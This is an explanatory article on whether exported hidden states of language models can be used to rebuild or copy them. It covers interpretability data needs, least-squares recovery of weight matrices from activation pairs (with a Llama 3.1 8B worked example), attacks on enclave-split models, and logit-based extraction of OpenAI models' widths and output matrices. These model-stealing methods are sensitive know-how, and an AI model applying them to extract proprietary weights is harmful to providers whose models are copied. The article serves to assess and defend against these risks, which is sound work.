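# Can bulk export of a language model's hidden states be used to rebuild or copy the model?

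## Hidden-state export and the three losses providers fear

A large language model predicts the next word of a text through a long series of calculations. The intermediate numbers are called hidden states, or activations. Anyone who runs an open model such as Google's Gemma on their own hardware can record them. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly return text, sometimes with a few probabilities, and keep the hidden states on their own servers.

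Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, want those numbers, and some of their main tools need a great many of them. Bulk export means handing over raw activations for millions to billions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Providers have reason to hesitate because much of a model's value lies in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and every activation is calculated using them. With enough activations, an outsider might be able to work backwards to the weights. Failing that, they might train a cheap copy, or at least find out how the provider designed the model.

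### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that stack dozens of similar layers. The model first splits its text into tokens. For example, "computation" may become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). A table called the embedding holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's row is the starting value of its residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The length of that vector, d, is the model's hidden width.

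Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, then scores the token's query against its own key and the keys of the tokens before it. The block converts these scores to proportions, uses them to take a weighted sum of the values, and multiplies the sum by one more matrix to get a vector of length d, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In "river bank", for example, this can add information about the river to the vector for "bank".

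The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. In its simplest form it computes

y = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b)

where x is the residual-stream vector after a rescaling step, W_in usually has several times d rows, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One row of W_in and the matching column of W_out make up a neuron. Many recent models use a third matrix as well. The layer adds y to the residual stream and the next layer begins.

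After the last layer, the output matrix turns the final hidden state into logits, one score for each item in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The output matrix is tall and thin, with a row for each vocabulary item and a column for each of the hidden state's d dimensions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that in Meta's LLaMA models, d is between 4,096 and 8,192 while the vocabulary has 32,000 items.

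An activation exported from layer 20 depends on all the weights below it, which are the same for every token, and on all the text up to that token. If the outsider also has the activation from an earlier point in the same calculation, they hold the input and output of a known type of calculation with unknown weights. How much this reveals about the weights depends on what lies between the two recording points, which may be a single matrix or twenty layers.

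### Why researchers ask for billions of vectors

Some interpretability methods are cheap. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. The demand for bulk data comes mainly from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the tools that grew out of them. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector x from one site in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. It has two steps:

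f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

Training pushes x̂ to match x while penalising the number of non-zero entries in f(x). The dictionary has far more entries than x, often tens of thousands and sometimes a million. Many of them are rarely active, so training needs a lot of text.

The largest public releases, both made by Google DeepMind for its own open models, show how much data this takes. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on three Gemma 2 models. They recorded activations at three sites per layer: inside the attention block, at the output of the feed-forward block, and in the residual stream after it. They trained the smallest dictionaries, with about 16,400 entries, on 4 billion tokens each, those with a million entries on 16 billion, and nearly all those in between on 8 billion. At 32-bit precision, the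 activations for 8 billion tokens from a single site of the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 100 tebibytes, or about 14 kilobytes per token. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes).

Lieberum and colleagues stored this much data instead of recomputing the activations because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings on the same data. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. Training a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model without delays also required the disks to deliver more than a gibibyte per second, far more than an ordinary text interface delivers.

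Training a transcoder requires matched pairs of vectors from both sides of a feed-forward block, which is more than an SAE needs. The transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input, also through a sparse dictionary, and researchers can use it to trace how a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the two smallest models, they added cross-layer transcoders, which take the feed-forward inputs of all layers together and predict all the outputs. Google DeepMind (2025) put the storage for the release at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times that of the first *Gemma Scope*.

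Nobody outside the companies can do this with a closed model. In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and counted 25 on interpretability. Of these, 14 were based on models from the researchers' own organisation, nine on open models, and two on several kinds of access. None relied on a provider's interface alone. Many of the 12 researchers they interviewed, especially academics, said that lack of access decided which projects they took up, and one said of interpretability that "all the techniques are based on activations".

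### Design details, weights and distillation

People who worry about "model theft" through activations may mean any of three losses. The distinction matters because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The mildest of the three losses is the loss of design details (the hidden width, the number of layers and the sizes of the blocks). The number of entries in one raw residual-stream vector is the hidden width, so an outsider learns it from the first token without any clever attack. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that, in general, even an interface that conceals the exact parameters would reveal a good deal of the architecture, such as the number and size of the attention and feed-forward layers. It is harder to say whether this matters, but providers evidently think it does, since OpenAI withheld the architecture and model size from its technical report on GPT-4,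 citing competition and safety. Bucknall and Trager add that a model's size, though of little direct use for reproducing the model, can give rivals a target to build towards.

Weight reconstruction is much more serious. It means recovering the weight matrices or other values that compute the same function. Different weights can behave identically. For example, swapping two neurons in W_in and making the same swap in W_out leaves the block's output unchanged. An attacker can therefore hope to recover a block only up to symmetry, but this is no disadvantage in practice. Someone with working weights can run the model where the provider can't oversee its use. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) gives further reasons to protect parameters: training is expensive, having the weights makes it easier to construct inputs that fool the model,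 and the weights may contain sensitive information about the training data.

Distillation can give an attacker a useful model without any of the original weights. The attacker trains their own model, the student, to imitate the outputs or hidden states of the provider's model, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and be much smaller. Carlini and colleagues follow earlier work in separating fidelity attacks, where the copy should agree with the target on all inputs, from accuracy attacks, where it only needs to perform as well in some domain. Reconstruction is a fidelity attack, while most distillation is an accuracy attack. The distinction matters little to a company whose competitor has a good enough student, but it greatly affects what the data must contain.

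Distillation also shows why the right measure is marginal risk, the risk that export adds to what outsiders can already do. Text alone is enough for distillation, and anyone with an account can collect it. The hidden width may not be secret either, since Carlini and colleagues recovered it for several OpenAI models through an ordinary interface. A rival may be able to get the width for a few hundred dollars even if the provider refuses to export activations.

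### Four properties of an export

"Access to activations" can mean very different arrangements. At least four properties could change the risk, and a provider can set each more or less independently.

Sites come first because they determine which calculations have both their inputs and outputs exposed. An SAE on the residual stream in the middle of the network needs one site. A transcoder needs two, one on each side of a single feed-forward block. This makes transcoder data hard to call harmless. A transcoder is already an approximate copy of the block, though its makers want it for legibility and not to replace the original. It learns from the same pairs of vectors that someone would collect to imitate the block, and the only open question is how good the imitation can get.

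The number of tokens ranges from a few thousand, enough for a simple probe, to the 16 billion used to train the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries. More data is presumably worse for the provider, but there is no reason to expect the three losses to grow at the same rate. The first vector reveals the model's width. Solving for one matrix takes about as many independent vectors as the matrix has columns, which is in the thousands. A student model may keep improving with much more data than that.

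Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each entry. Rounding errors hurt an attacker who solves equations, and may hurt a researcher less. Lieberum and colleagues kept everything at 32 bits while training their SAEs, but found that running the finished SAEs and the Gemma models in a 16-bit format had a negligible effect on quality. This is mildly encouraging for exporting hidden states at lower precision, although they didn't test training an SAE on such data.

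The last property is whether the outsider can only read vectors or can also write them. Bucknall and Trager separate these in their taxonomy of access as "inspecting" and "modifying", and a provider may grant either without the other. With read-only access, the outsider submits any text they choose and receives activations, but the vectors that reach a block deep in the network are whatever the lower layers compute from that text. With chosen-input access, the outsider can put in their own vectors. Interpretability researchers use this for ablation, where they set part of the model to zero or to its average to see what breaks, and for path patching, where they copy one attention head's activations from a run on one input into a run on another. An attacker would want it because, as the work of Milli and colleagues below shows, it is much easier to learn how a function responds to small changes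 if you can make those changes yourself.

### The concern as researchers have stated it

The fear of reconstruction is most explicit in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, in which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should give outside evaluators deeper access before release. They describe the risks at each level of access. They write that the deepest level, white-box access, provides activations and gradients that make it easier to reverse engineer the model and potentially to "recover internal parameters", embedding layers or even weights, citing one study for each. They add that companies can reduce the risk by using interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers or by having the evaluators work on site.

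Their table of access types lists observing inner activations as grey-box access, one level below white-box access, which is the ability to view and change internal states, including gradients. A read-only export would therefore be grey-box, and the reverse engineering they warn of at that level is the recovery of architectural details from log-probabilities. The remedy, an interface that keeps the weights on the server, protects against someone who copies the file. But if the interface returns activations, it does not by itself protect against someone who infers the weights from them.

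Earlier writers were more tentative. Bucknall and Trager's discussion of the dangers of access is about capabilities spreading to other developers, chiefly through imitation of a model's text output. They do not claim that activations would reveal weights. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed as an open question how forms of access between black-box and white-box "affect the risk of model theft or duplication". They observed that black-box access already permits distillation and that logits already reveal the hidden width, and asked how much further risk intermediate access would add. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, complained that decisions about access rest largely on theoretical risks and benefits because evidence is scarce. They also noted that users may be able to learn about one component of a model from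 access to another.

By January 2026 the open question had become a warning with citations. The three cited studies did not directly settle the question, because all of them predate the warning by some years and none tested bulk export of activations.

For internal parameters, Charnock and colleagues cite *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). Milli and colleagues studied companies that explain a model's decision by showing which parts of the input mattered, often using the gradient, which is the list of numbers that gives how fast the output changes as each entry of the input changes. They assumed an attacker who picks inputs and receives both the model's output and this gradient. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w, so one query reveals the whole model.

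Their main theorem extends the idea to a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons, f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0). Each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, and these boundaries divide the space into cells. Within a cell, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When the input crosses a single boundary, the gradient jumps by exactly wᵢAᵢ, up to sign, which is the neuron's weight vector scaled by its output weight. The attacker therefore draws a random line through the space, finds the jumps along it by binary search, and recovers one neuron's scaled weight vector from each jump. Solving 2h linear equations then determines the signs. The procedure needs on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the input's length d, while an attacker who sees only outputs needs about d times as many.

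This method provably reconstructs the model, but it does not carry over to a transformer as it stands. The proof requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more neurons than input dimensions. A transformer's feed-forward block usually has several times more. In their experiments, Milli and colleagues used a looser method, closer to distillation, and trained a substitute network to match the gradients of small image classifiers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks through model explanations, summarises the best-known result. On handwritten digits, the substitute reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while an attacker with only labels needed 1,000 queries. For larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries by about a factor of ten.

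A gradient also differs from an activation in that it describes how a calculation responds to change, so it reflects the weights fairly directly, while an activation is only the calculation's output. Someone with chosen-input access can estimate gradients from outputs by inserting a vector, inserting it again with one entry slightly changed, and dividing the difference in the outputs by the size of the change. Read-only access does not allow this at will.

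Carlini and colleagues are cited for the extraction of embedding layers. Their attacker had only an ordinary commercial interface, with log-probabilities and the option to bias the logits, and never saw an activation. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues are cited for the extraction of weights. Their attacker computed hidden states from a public text encoder and recovered the single private layer that the target's owner had put on top. The attacker had to know the vectors entering that layer but did not have to choose them, so this attack is the closest of the three to a read-only export. However, it recovered only one small classification layer, not the body of a language model.

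The concern has some basis, because bulk export would weaken several of the protections that production language models have against reconstruction attacks like Milli's. Carlini and colleagues explain why these attacks do not scale to such models: the models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot make small changes to it; they contain attention, normalisation and residual connections; they use functions other than ReLU; they are vastly larger; and their outputs have limited precision. If the provider records vectors on both sides of a feed-forward block, the attacker can study that block separately from attention and the residual connection around it. If the attacker can also insert vectors, they can make small changes that token input would prevent. Exporting the vectors as 32-bit numbers would also make precision less of an obstacle.

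## What linear algebra recovers from exported activations

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, which are about the easiest part of the network to recover from data. Each matrix W maps an input vector x to an output vector y = W · x, with no nonlinear function in between. Someone with enough pairs of x and y can solve for W using basic linear algebra, and they do not have to choose the inputs. Read-only access is therefore enough if the export includes both the matrix's inputs and its outputs.

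### Solving for a matrix from pairs of vectors

Suppose the export shows that a 2×2 matrix maps the input (1, 0) to (2, 1) and the input (1, 1) to (5, 1). The first output is the matrix's first column, (2, 1). The second output is the sum of the two columns, so the second column is (5, 1) − (2, 1) = (3, 0). These two pairs determine all four entries because neither input is a multiple of the other. The input (2, 0) would have added no information, since its output, (4, 2), follows from the first pair.

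The same reasoning works for a matrix with n columns. Put N input vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y, so that Y = W · X. If N equals n and no input is a weighted sum of the others, then W = Y · X⁻¹. Real exports contain rounding errors, so an attacker would collect more than n tokens and take the matrix that makes the total squared error smallest. This is the least-squares solution:

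Ŵ = Y · Xᵀ · (X · Xᵀ)⁻¹

Each row of W can be solved for separately using the same inputs, so the number of tokens needed depends only on the number of columns, n. A bias vector acts like one extra column and raises the minimum to n + 1.

### A worked example with Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is an open model, so its weights don't need to be recovered, but its fairly typical dimensions make it a useful example. The hidden width is 4,096, and each feed-forward block has 14,336 neurons. The block's last matrix, W_out, is also called the down-projection because it maps the 14,336 neuron activations back to 4,096 numbers. It holds 58.7 million weights.

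To solve for this matrix, an outsider needs the neuron activations and the block's output for at least 14,336 independent tokens, roughly the number in a 10,000-word text. Each token requires 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 numbers, so at two bytes per number the full set takes about 0.53 GB. Recording the same two sites in all 32 layers from the same text would take about 17 GB and allow the outsider to recover all 32 down-projections, which together make up nearly a quarter of the model's weights.

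Suppose the provider exports the residual stream from one site in the middle of the model for a billion tokens. At 4,096 two-byte values per token, the export is 8.2 TB, roughly 500 times the size of the model's weights, which take up about 16 GB in the same format. It still does not contain both the inputs and the outputs of any matrix. After normalisation, the vectors are the inputs to the next layer's query, key and value matrices, but the outputs of those matrices are missing. Each vector is also the sum of a token's embedding and the outputs of every block so far, and the individual contributions cannot be determined from the sum alone. An outsider who knows the text could try to fit all the lower layers at once, but that is a nonlinear problem with billions of unknowns, which least squares does not solve.

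The size of an export is therefore a poor measure of how much it reveals about the model. If a provider exported every intermediate vector in every layer, 14,336 independent tokens would in principle be enough to solve for all the matrices inside the layers. That export would contain about 51,200 numbers per token in each layer and take up about 47 GB, less than a hundredth of the size of the billion residual vectors.

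### What each export site exposes

The table applies the same test to the sites researchers are most likely to request. The token counts are minimums for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Exported vectors | What an outsider can solve for | Independent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the first layer | The embedding matrix, row by row, with no equations to solve | 128,256 (each vocabulary item once) |
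| Residual stream at one middle site | No matrix | – |
| Feed-forward block's input and output | No matrix by linear algebra alone | – |
| Neuron activations and the block's output | The down-projection | 14,336 |
| Neuron activations and the block's input | W_in in a simple ReLU block; in a gated block such as Llama's, only if the two factors of each activation are separate | 4,096 or more |
| Attention patterns and values, with the attention block's input | The value matrix and, for each head, the product of the query and key matrices | More than 4,096 |
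| Final hidden state and logits | The output matrix | 4,096 |

The residual stream before the first layer is the simplest case. In a model like Llama, it is the token's row in the embedding table, so each new vocabulary item in the exported data reveals another row. Some models, including Google's Gemma, also use this table as their output matrix, so the export reveals that matrix too. Interpretability researchers lose little if the provider leaves these activations out.

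Weights are harder to recover from neuron activations, because these have passed through a nonlinear function. With ReLU, a neuron's activation is a linear function of the block's input whenever it is positive, so the outsider can solve for that neuron's row of W_in using only the tokens where this happens. Llama's neurons multiply two linear functions of the input together after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. The product alone gives no linear equation, but if the provider exports the two factors separately, the outsider can recover both weight matrices.

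The difference between the logarithms of two attention proportions equals the difference between their underlying scores. Each score depends linearly on the unknown product of the query and key matrices, so every pair of proportions gives another linear equation for that product. The value matrix is easier to recover because each value is the block's input times that matrix.

An outsider who has the final hidden state and the logits can recover the output matrix itself. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the logits alone allow recovery only up to a rotation.

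A transcoder needs pairs of a feed-forward block's inputs and outputs, but these pairs give no linear system because the neuron activations between them are missing. Recovering the weights from these pairs takes other methods, such as the one in Hasan and Vassilev's *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), where the attacker chooses the block's inputs. Hasan and Vassilev also point out that anyone who has the residual stream before and after the block can subtract one from the other to get the block's output. A provider that refuses to export feed-forward outputs would therefore still reveal them by exporting the residual stream on both sides.

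Subtraction can also expose a whole matrix that no single site reveals. Suppose a provider exported the three sites that *Gemma Scope* used, for every layer of a model built like Llama. The attention site holds the combined output of the heads, which is the input to the attention block's last matrix. An outsider can calculate that matrix's output by taking the residual stream at the end of the layer and subtracting the feed-forward output and the previous layer's residual stream. With both the input and the output, the outsider can solve for the matrix in every layer after the first, using 4,096 independent tokens. (Gemma 2 has an extra normalisation step after this matrix, which makes the equations harder.) None of the three sites looks dangerous on its own, so a provider has to assess them together.

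### What the equations leave undetermined

Some weights affect the model's behaviour only in combination, so no amount of data about that behaviour can determine them individually. The main example is the query and key matrices. Attention scores depend only on the product W_Qᵀ · W_K, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For instance, doubling every query and halving every key leaves every score unchanged. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows that the value matrix and the matrix after it also matter only through their product. Normalisation adds another ambiguity because, after rescaling the vector, it multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which an attacker cannot separate from the matching column of the next matrix.

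Zheng and colleagues studied a block without positional encoding. Llama rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position before multiplying them together, so fewer pairs of query and key matrices are interchangeable. Exporting the queries and keys themselves removes the ambiguity, because each matrix then has its own inputs and outputs.

Like the reordering of neurons, this ambiguity gives the provider little protection, because any split with the right product gives a working block. It matters mainly to someone trying to prove that a copied model contains particular stolen weights.

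### Weak directions and rounding

The main difficulty is getting inputs that differ enough. Suppose the second input in the two-by-two example is (1, 0.01) instead of (1, 1). The true output is now (2.03, 1). If the export rounds to one decimal place, this becomes (2.0, 1.0), the same as the first output, and the attacker concludes that the second column is (0, 0) when it is really (3, 0). The two inputs are still independent, but they are so similar that rounding removes the difference between their outputs.

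Hidden states from natural text have this problem on a larger scale, since they vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. If the outputs carry independent errors of typical size s, then the error in the recovered matrix along a given direction is about

s / (r · √N)

where r is the typical size of the inputs along that direction and N is the number of tokens. A direction in which the inputs are a hundred times smaller has a hundred times the error. The extreme case is a ReLU neuron that never fires on the exported text. Its column in the down-projection multiplies nothing but zeros, so the data say nothing about it. An attacker who can choose the text has a way round this, because they can look for documents that set off the rare neurons.

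Exporting a hundred times as many tokens only cuts the error to a tenth. A few thousand tokens would not cover all the directions in a large matrix, but a billion would include many examples of rare text and average out much of the rounding error.

The provider's rounding also affects recovery. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds each number by up to about 0.4 per cent. If the provider exports the numbers exactly as the model used them, the inputs in X contain no error, and only the outputs contain rounding error. If the weights are stored in the same format, an estimate within about 0.2 per cent of a weight then rounds to exactly the right number. If the provider rounds more coarsely than the model does, the inputs contain errors too. Least squares then tends to underestimate the matrix along the weak directions, and more tokens do not correct that. Zheng and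 colleagues add that an attacker cannot recover precision lost in the returned values by calculating at higher precision.

Even if the export has poor coverage, an attacker may recover a matrix that works well for ordinary documents, though many of its entries are wrong. By the formula, the largest errors are in directions that text rarely uses, so they seldom affect the output on similar text. The matrix would do worse on unusual inputs, such as a language that hardly appears in the export.

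### A private last layer on a public encoder

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the method on real language models. They attacked text classifiers, using BERT as the public encoder that turns a text into a vector. The attacker ran BERT on each text to get the private layer's inputs and queried the classifier to get the layer's outputs. Carlini and colleagues call the method almost identical to their own, apart from the public encoder.

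The classifier returned log-probabilities instead of logits, so the attacker could not learn the logits' absolute level, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, whose core attack took 20 lines of code, subtracted the first class's log-probability from each of the others to cancel the unknown level, then solved for the remaining differences. The recovered layer gives the same probabilities as the original.

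The attack worked completely when the owner had left BERT unchanged and trained only the last layer. The larger of the two BERT models produces vectors with 768 entries. On a task that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative, 769 queries, the theoretical minimum, gave a copy that agreed with the target on every validation input. A task with three classes needed about twice as many queries as the vector has entries. The attacker could use ordinary sentences from the task, so the queries looked just like legitimate use. This result is also some of the best evidence that natural text can cover the input directions well enough, at least for a vector of this size. However, agreement is a lenient test, because a layer with fairly inaccurate weights could still choose the same labels.

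The attack did much worse when the owner had trained BERT together with the last layer, as owners usually would, because the public BERT then gave only approximate hidden states. Training both raised the target's accuracy on the film-review sentences from 75 to 91 per cent. Agreement between the copy and the target fell to 83 per cent on the film reviews after 1,821 queries, and to 44 per cent on the three-class task after 3,456, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered some of the loss by first training an imitation of the whole classifier and then solving for the last layer with the imitation's hidden states. With a moderate number of queries, this was more accurate than imitation alone in nearly all their comparisons, by up to three percentage points.

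The frozen case is the relevant one for a provider considering bulk export, because an export supplies the real hidden states. The attack on fully trained models failed because the attacker had to guess them. The experiment did not test the attack at larger scale. Its private layer had two or three rows and 768 columns, while the down-projection in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. The extra rows don't increase the number of tokens the attacker needs, but the extra columns mean the text has to cover many more directions.

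Attackers who control the layer's input avoid the coverage problem. *SEEK* (2022) describes such an attack on a secure-inference protocol. The attacker manipulates the second-to-last layer until only one entry of the last layer's input is nonzero. The outputs then show the differences between the weights for that entry, and the attacker repeats this for each entry.

### Models split between an enclave and ordinary hardware

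Companies that install a proprietary model on a customer's device face a similar problem, because the customer can watch the calculation. They can protect the model with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the processor that the device's owner cannot look into. Enclaves are too slow to run a whole language model, so engineers run a small part of it inside and send the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The owner can see everything that passes between the enclave and the GPU.

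The best-known attacks in this field use a public model related to the target, which is easier than solving for the weights by least squares. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) attacked five ways of splitting image classifiers. Their attacker copied the weights visible on the GPU, filled the gaps from a public model of the same design, and trained the result on a few of the target's answers. The copies were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as those of an attacker who saw only the answers, compared with 4.3 times for copies of a completely unprotected model. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked language models whose owners had shuffled and rescaled the columns of each matrix before sending it to the GPU. Neither operation changes a column's direction, so Wang's team matched each disguised column to the most similar one in the public model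 that the owner had started from, and got over 98 per cent of the matches right. They also proposed a better disguise, which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, again using the public model.

These success rates do not apply to bulk export. The attackers already had some of the weights, or a disguised version of all of them, and they knew of a public model that closely resembled the target. Someone who receives activations from a closed model trained from scratch has neither.

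Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both mask the vectors that leave the enclave. The enclave adds a random vector r to the true input x, the GPU returns W · (x + r), and the enclave subtracts W · r, which it or the model's owner has computed beforehand. The GPU's owner sees neither the true input nor the true output. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) explain why masking is needed in *SLIP*, a Microsoft design that keeps the most valuable part of each chosen matrix on a secure machine. An attacker could use that machine's outputs to extract or approximate the weights it holds. They therefore assume an attacker who can query the machine freely, and they mask everything it returns.

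Computing W · r for a new mask r takes as much work as the multiplication the enclave is meant to avoid, so some systems prepare a few masks in advance and mix them in random proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that linear algebra defeats this shortcut. Every mixture of the same K masks lies in one K-dimensional space, and an attacker who observes enough calculations can identify that space and separate it from the rest. In one such system, this revealed the secret order in which the owner had shuffled the weights. The attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B and also worked on models with 405 billion parameters. A provider that tried to disguise exported activations with noise from a small fixed set would have the same weakness.

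## Attacks on production models through their logits

An outsider who has both the final hidden states and the logits can solve for the output matrix by least squares. In 2024, two research teams showed that the logits alone reveal nearly as much, and one team computed some of the weights of models OpenAI was then selling. Neither team had access to the models' activations, so their results show how much outsiders could learn without an export.

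### Why logits reveal the hidden width

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 items computes 100,000 logits for each prompt, all from a final hidden state with perhaps 4,096 entries. If W is the output matrix and h is the final hidden state, with d entries, the logits are W · h, a weighted sum of the d columns of W. The logit vectors can therefore vary in only d independent ways, however long they are.

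Suppose a toy model has four vocabulary items and a hidden width of two, and the rows of its output matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Final hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The logits for C are twice those for A plus those for B. Any fourth prompt would also give logits that are some mixture of those for A and B. An attacker who notices this can conclude that the hidden width is two without seeing a hidden state.

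The general argument uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. If the logit vectors for n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q cannot exceed d, and it reaches d once the attacker has tried enough different prompts.

Because of rounding errors, no real logit vector is an exact mixture of the others, so attackers use singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and Σ holds a singular value for each direction, which measures how much the logits vary along it. About d of these values are large and the rest are close to zero, so the position of the steepest drop gives the width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047 and attributed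 the missing dimension to the model's normalisation. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757.

The same data also give the output matrix W, but multiplied by an unknown matrix G. In the toy example, the attacker can put the logits for A and B side by side to get a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This is W · G, where G is a two-by-two matrix whose columns are the secret hidden states of A and B. W · G produces the same logits as W if each hidden state h is replaced with G⁻¹ · h, because W · h = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h). SVD also gives W multiplied by an unknown matrix, with less rounding error. For a model with a width of 4,096, the unknown matrix has 16.8 million entries.

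### Prices for five OpenAI models

No commercial interface returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to read any logit they wanted. They added a large bias to four tokens, which pushed these into the top five alongside the token that the model would otherwise have ranked first. Subtracting that token's log-probability from a biased token's cancels the unknown normalizing term they share, as in the attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. Subtracting the bias then leaves the difference between the two logits. They repeated this with four new tokens at a time to recover logits for the whole vocabulary, with about 23 bits of precision. To find only the model's width, d, they needed logits for slightly more than d tokens for each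 prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five models that the company offered on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

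OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. To keep the weights secure, the team estimated the cost of extracting the matrix from the last three models but did not extract it.

The typical error in the recovered weights was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the team's tests on open models. The team measured these errors after using the true matrix to find the best possible G. They show that the attack found the right d-dimensional space almost exactly, but a real attacker would not have the true matrix and would still not know G.

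### What else the logits disclosed

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta developed a very similar method at the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have raised the count. Most known models of that width use about 7 billion parameters for each token, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo did too. They added that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token. A rival who knows the width can therefore make a reasonable guess at the cost of running the model, but can't be sure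 of its size.

Finlayson and colleagues focused more on the d-dimensional space itself, which they call the model's image. Even a little further training changes the image, so it can serve as a signature. They showed that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's image but not the images of the checkpoints before and after it. A customer could use this to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits change but the image does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes too, the output matrix has changed.

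Once someone has collected d full outputs, they can also use the image to calculate the rest of any new output from only d of its values. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduced the number of calls needed for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800.

More recently, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that log-probabilities can also reveal the number format of a model's logits. All log-probabilities in one answer differ from the logits by the same constant, so the researchers searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 values, gives numbers that a given format can represent. Bfloat16 has only 65,536 possible values, so the search takes milliseconds. They concluded that OpenAI computed logits at 32 bits for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but in bfloat16 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They describe the leak as minor and of little use to an attacker.

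### What the main interfaces return now

Carlini and colleagues explain in a blog post about the attack that they had known the method since 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined log-probabilities with a logit bias. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

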